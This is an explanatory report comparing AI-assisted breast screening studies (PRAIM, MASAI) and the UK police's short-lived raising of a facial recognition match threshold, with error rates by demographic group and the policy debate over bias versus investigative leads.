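Breast screening provides unusually good field evidence on graded reports, because it involves hundreds of thousands of people and most cancers are eventually diagnosed. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every set of X-ray images. Both large studies below used software to change how much attention each set received.

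#### PRAIM, an observational study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites. The software tagged images as normal if it made a confident prediction of no cancer, which it did for more than half. If it made a confident prediction of cancer and the radiologist had recorded the images as unsuspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again at a marked area. For predictions in between, the software showed no label.

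The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% after statistical adjustment. Detection rose without more women being called back for further tests. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second-look alert appeared for 3,959 women. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 cases and called back 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. About one alert in 20 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. The alerts were still well worth having because they were rare (1.5% of examinations) and took little effort to check. The other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway.

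Radiologists spent roughly 40% less time on images the software tagged normal than on those with no tag. Part of that difference must come from normal images being easier to read, so the tags didn't save the full 40%. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in images tagged normal. Leaving those images unread would have saved far more work but missed these cancers.

PRAIM's weakness is that radiologists chose, case by case, whether to open the images in the software's viewer, so the women in the two groups may have differed before anyone read their images. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists did the reading and for what the software predicted, but adjustment can't remove unmeasured differences. The 2025 paper also has no figures for interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening, so it doesn't show how many cancers the software and radiologists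 missed together.

#### MASAI, a randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial avoids the selection problem by assigning women to two groups at random. In one group, software gave each set of images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the sets scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists had the score and marks on suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every set without software.

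Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the MASAI trial's detection and workload results in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in a 2026 follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
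|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Image readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The trial's main aim was to show that interval cancers wouldn't rise by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the software reduced it.

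The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because the group with software had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so could be cancers found years early, which is good, or ones that would never have caused trouble, in which case treating them did harm. The extra detections included 23 in situ cancers, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous. Longer follow-up should help distinguish the cancers found early from the harmless ones.

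MASAI is the stronger evidence that the whole arrangement works, and PRAIM makes it more plausible that a similar one works in ordinary clinics with many different radiologists. Neither study isolates the effect of the display. In MASAI the software changed both the number of readers and what they saw, and neither study compared one label with two. PRAIM's sequence probably transfers best to a fault detector: the radiologist forms an opinion first, and the system interrupts only if its assessment strongly conflicts with that opinion.

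Both programmes had trained readers, frequent cases and eventual feedback. They also counted harm to the patient against the policy. British police had to choose a threshold without most of those advantages.

### A threshold change that lasted a month

UK police search for unidentified suspects by comparing an image, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The search returns a list of similar faces whose scores reach a threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe what happened when police chiefs raised that threshold.

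In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned test that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the old threshold was restored the following month.

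#### The error rates

In the tests reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with and without a matching photo of the volunteer in the collection. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold. The last four columns give the share of searches that returned a false candidate when the right person wasn't in the collection.

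| Threshold | Right person returned | False candidate, all | Black women | Black men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |

At a setting of 0.80, the false positive rate was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people. Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings, which matches the 9.9% and 0.1% in the table. That ratio is unreliable because the 0.1% for white women is probably a single search. It is also a poor guide to harm, because at 0.70 it falls to about five while the gap between Black and white women grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

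Results also differed by race at the highest threshold, 0.90. There were no false candidates for anyone, but the software returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

A false candidate harms somebody in the custody collection, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the CCTV image. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who these people would be if the searched photos had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the top false candidates but made up about 1% of the arrests, while White men would be 29% but made up 69%.

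#### What did the police lose?

A potential match is only a face on a list, so the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't necessarily mean that detection got much worse. Two quite different explanations fit these figures.

In one, the higher threshold mostly removed false candidates. Suppose about 15% of searches were for someone in the database, and the new threshold returned the right person in 92% of those searches, as in the laboratory test at 0.90. That gives the 14%. For the figure to have been 56% before the change, about half of the remaining searches must have returned only wrong faces, which in the test would happen at a threshold somewhat below 0.70. For every 100 searches, the police would then have lost little more than one real match and avoided about 40 misleading lists.

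In the other explanation, the threshold removed many real matches. The National Physical Laboratory's photos were sharp and mostly taken from the front, whereas CCTV images are often blurred and taken from an angle. A blurred image of the right person may score well below 0.90, so the 92% figure wouldn't apply. The laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality.

It's probably a mixture, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of each. The Home Office and NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. One way to find out the mix would be to have trained examiners judge a few hundred searches that had a potential match only at the lower threshold, then follow up the results, rather than just count lists. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006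 searches of two databases, or 2%. If English results were similar, most of the lost "leads" would have been worthless, but the searches may not be comparable.

#### The case for the lower threshold, and against it

According to the NPCC documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but also made the searches much less useful. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". A missed match can leave a violent offender free, which is a real harm even if nobody can count it.

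The Home Office adds that people catch the software's mistakes. According to its *Summary* (2025) of the test, a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and police must seek other evidence before acting. The Home Office treats the results as intelligence, which can suggest a line of enquiry but isn't proof.

That defence depends on how well the people do their part, which the laboratory didn't test. The passport experiment gives reason for doubt, since trained staff got about half of their lists wrong. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) summarizes the police inspectorate's November 2026 report, which found that some investigators didn't know a match needed further enquiries before they acted on it. The inspectorate also found that officers relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases, and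 that some users searched with blurred images or images containing several faces.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also waste police time. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

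As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said this was "more by luck than design". A parliamentary briefing by POST has since linked the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Iain Gould's *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026) is a solicitor's account of what appears to be the same case.

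In terms of the cost rule, this dispute is about whose costs to include. Every day, the forces saw searches return nothing because the threshold was high. A low threshold mainly harmed people who might never learn why an officer had questioned them. A rule that includes only the operator's time and missed cases will nearly always favour showing more candidates.

The police also had options besides the two thresholds. In the laboratory test, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97.4% of the real matches and removed more than 90% of the false candidates that appeared at 0.80. The police could also have kept the weaker candidates but marked them as weak, or sent them only to specialist examiners. No published test shows whether either option would have worked on real CCTV images.

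#### The position in late 2026

Police now search more often. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count as 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That produced about 216,000 lists to review. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 18,000 hours, compared with 3,400 if only 14% of searches had returned a possible match. The 74% may cover a different set of searches from the earlier 56%, so it doesn't prove that the threshold has fallen further.

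The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also said that no comprehensive law governs its use. A week earlier, the government had announced plans for one in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The plans include a legal code of practice, independent testing for bias, and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. None of these was in force at the time of the announcement.

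The Home Office also says that a replacement algorithm, which it describes as free of bias, will be available to forces from 2027. The test supports the narrower claim, made in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), that the new software has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. The old software also showed no statistically significant difference between groups in false candidates at a threshold of 0.85, and it produced no false candidates at 0.90. Whether the replacement is fairer in use will depend on the threshold that police choose and on whether they keep it when the number of leads falls. According to the same summary, the police will decide on later changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy".
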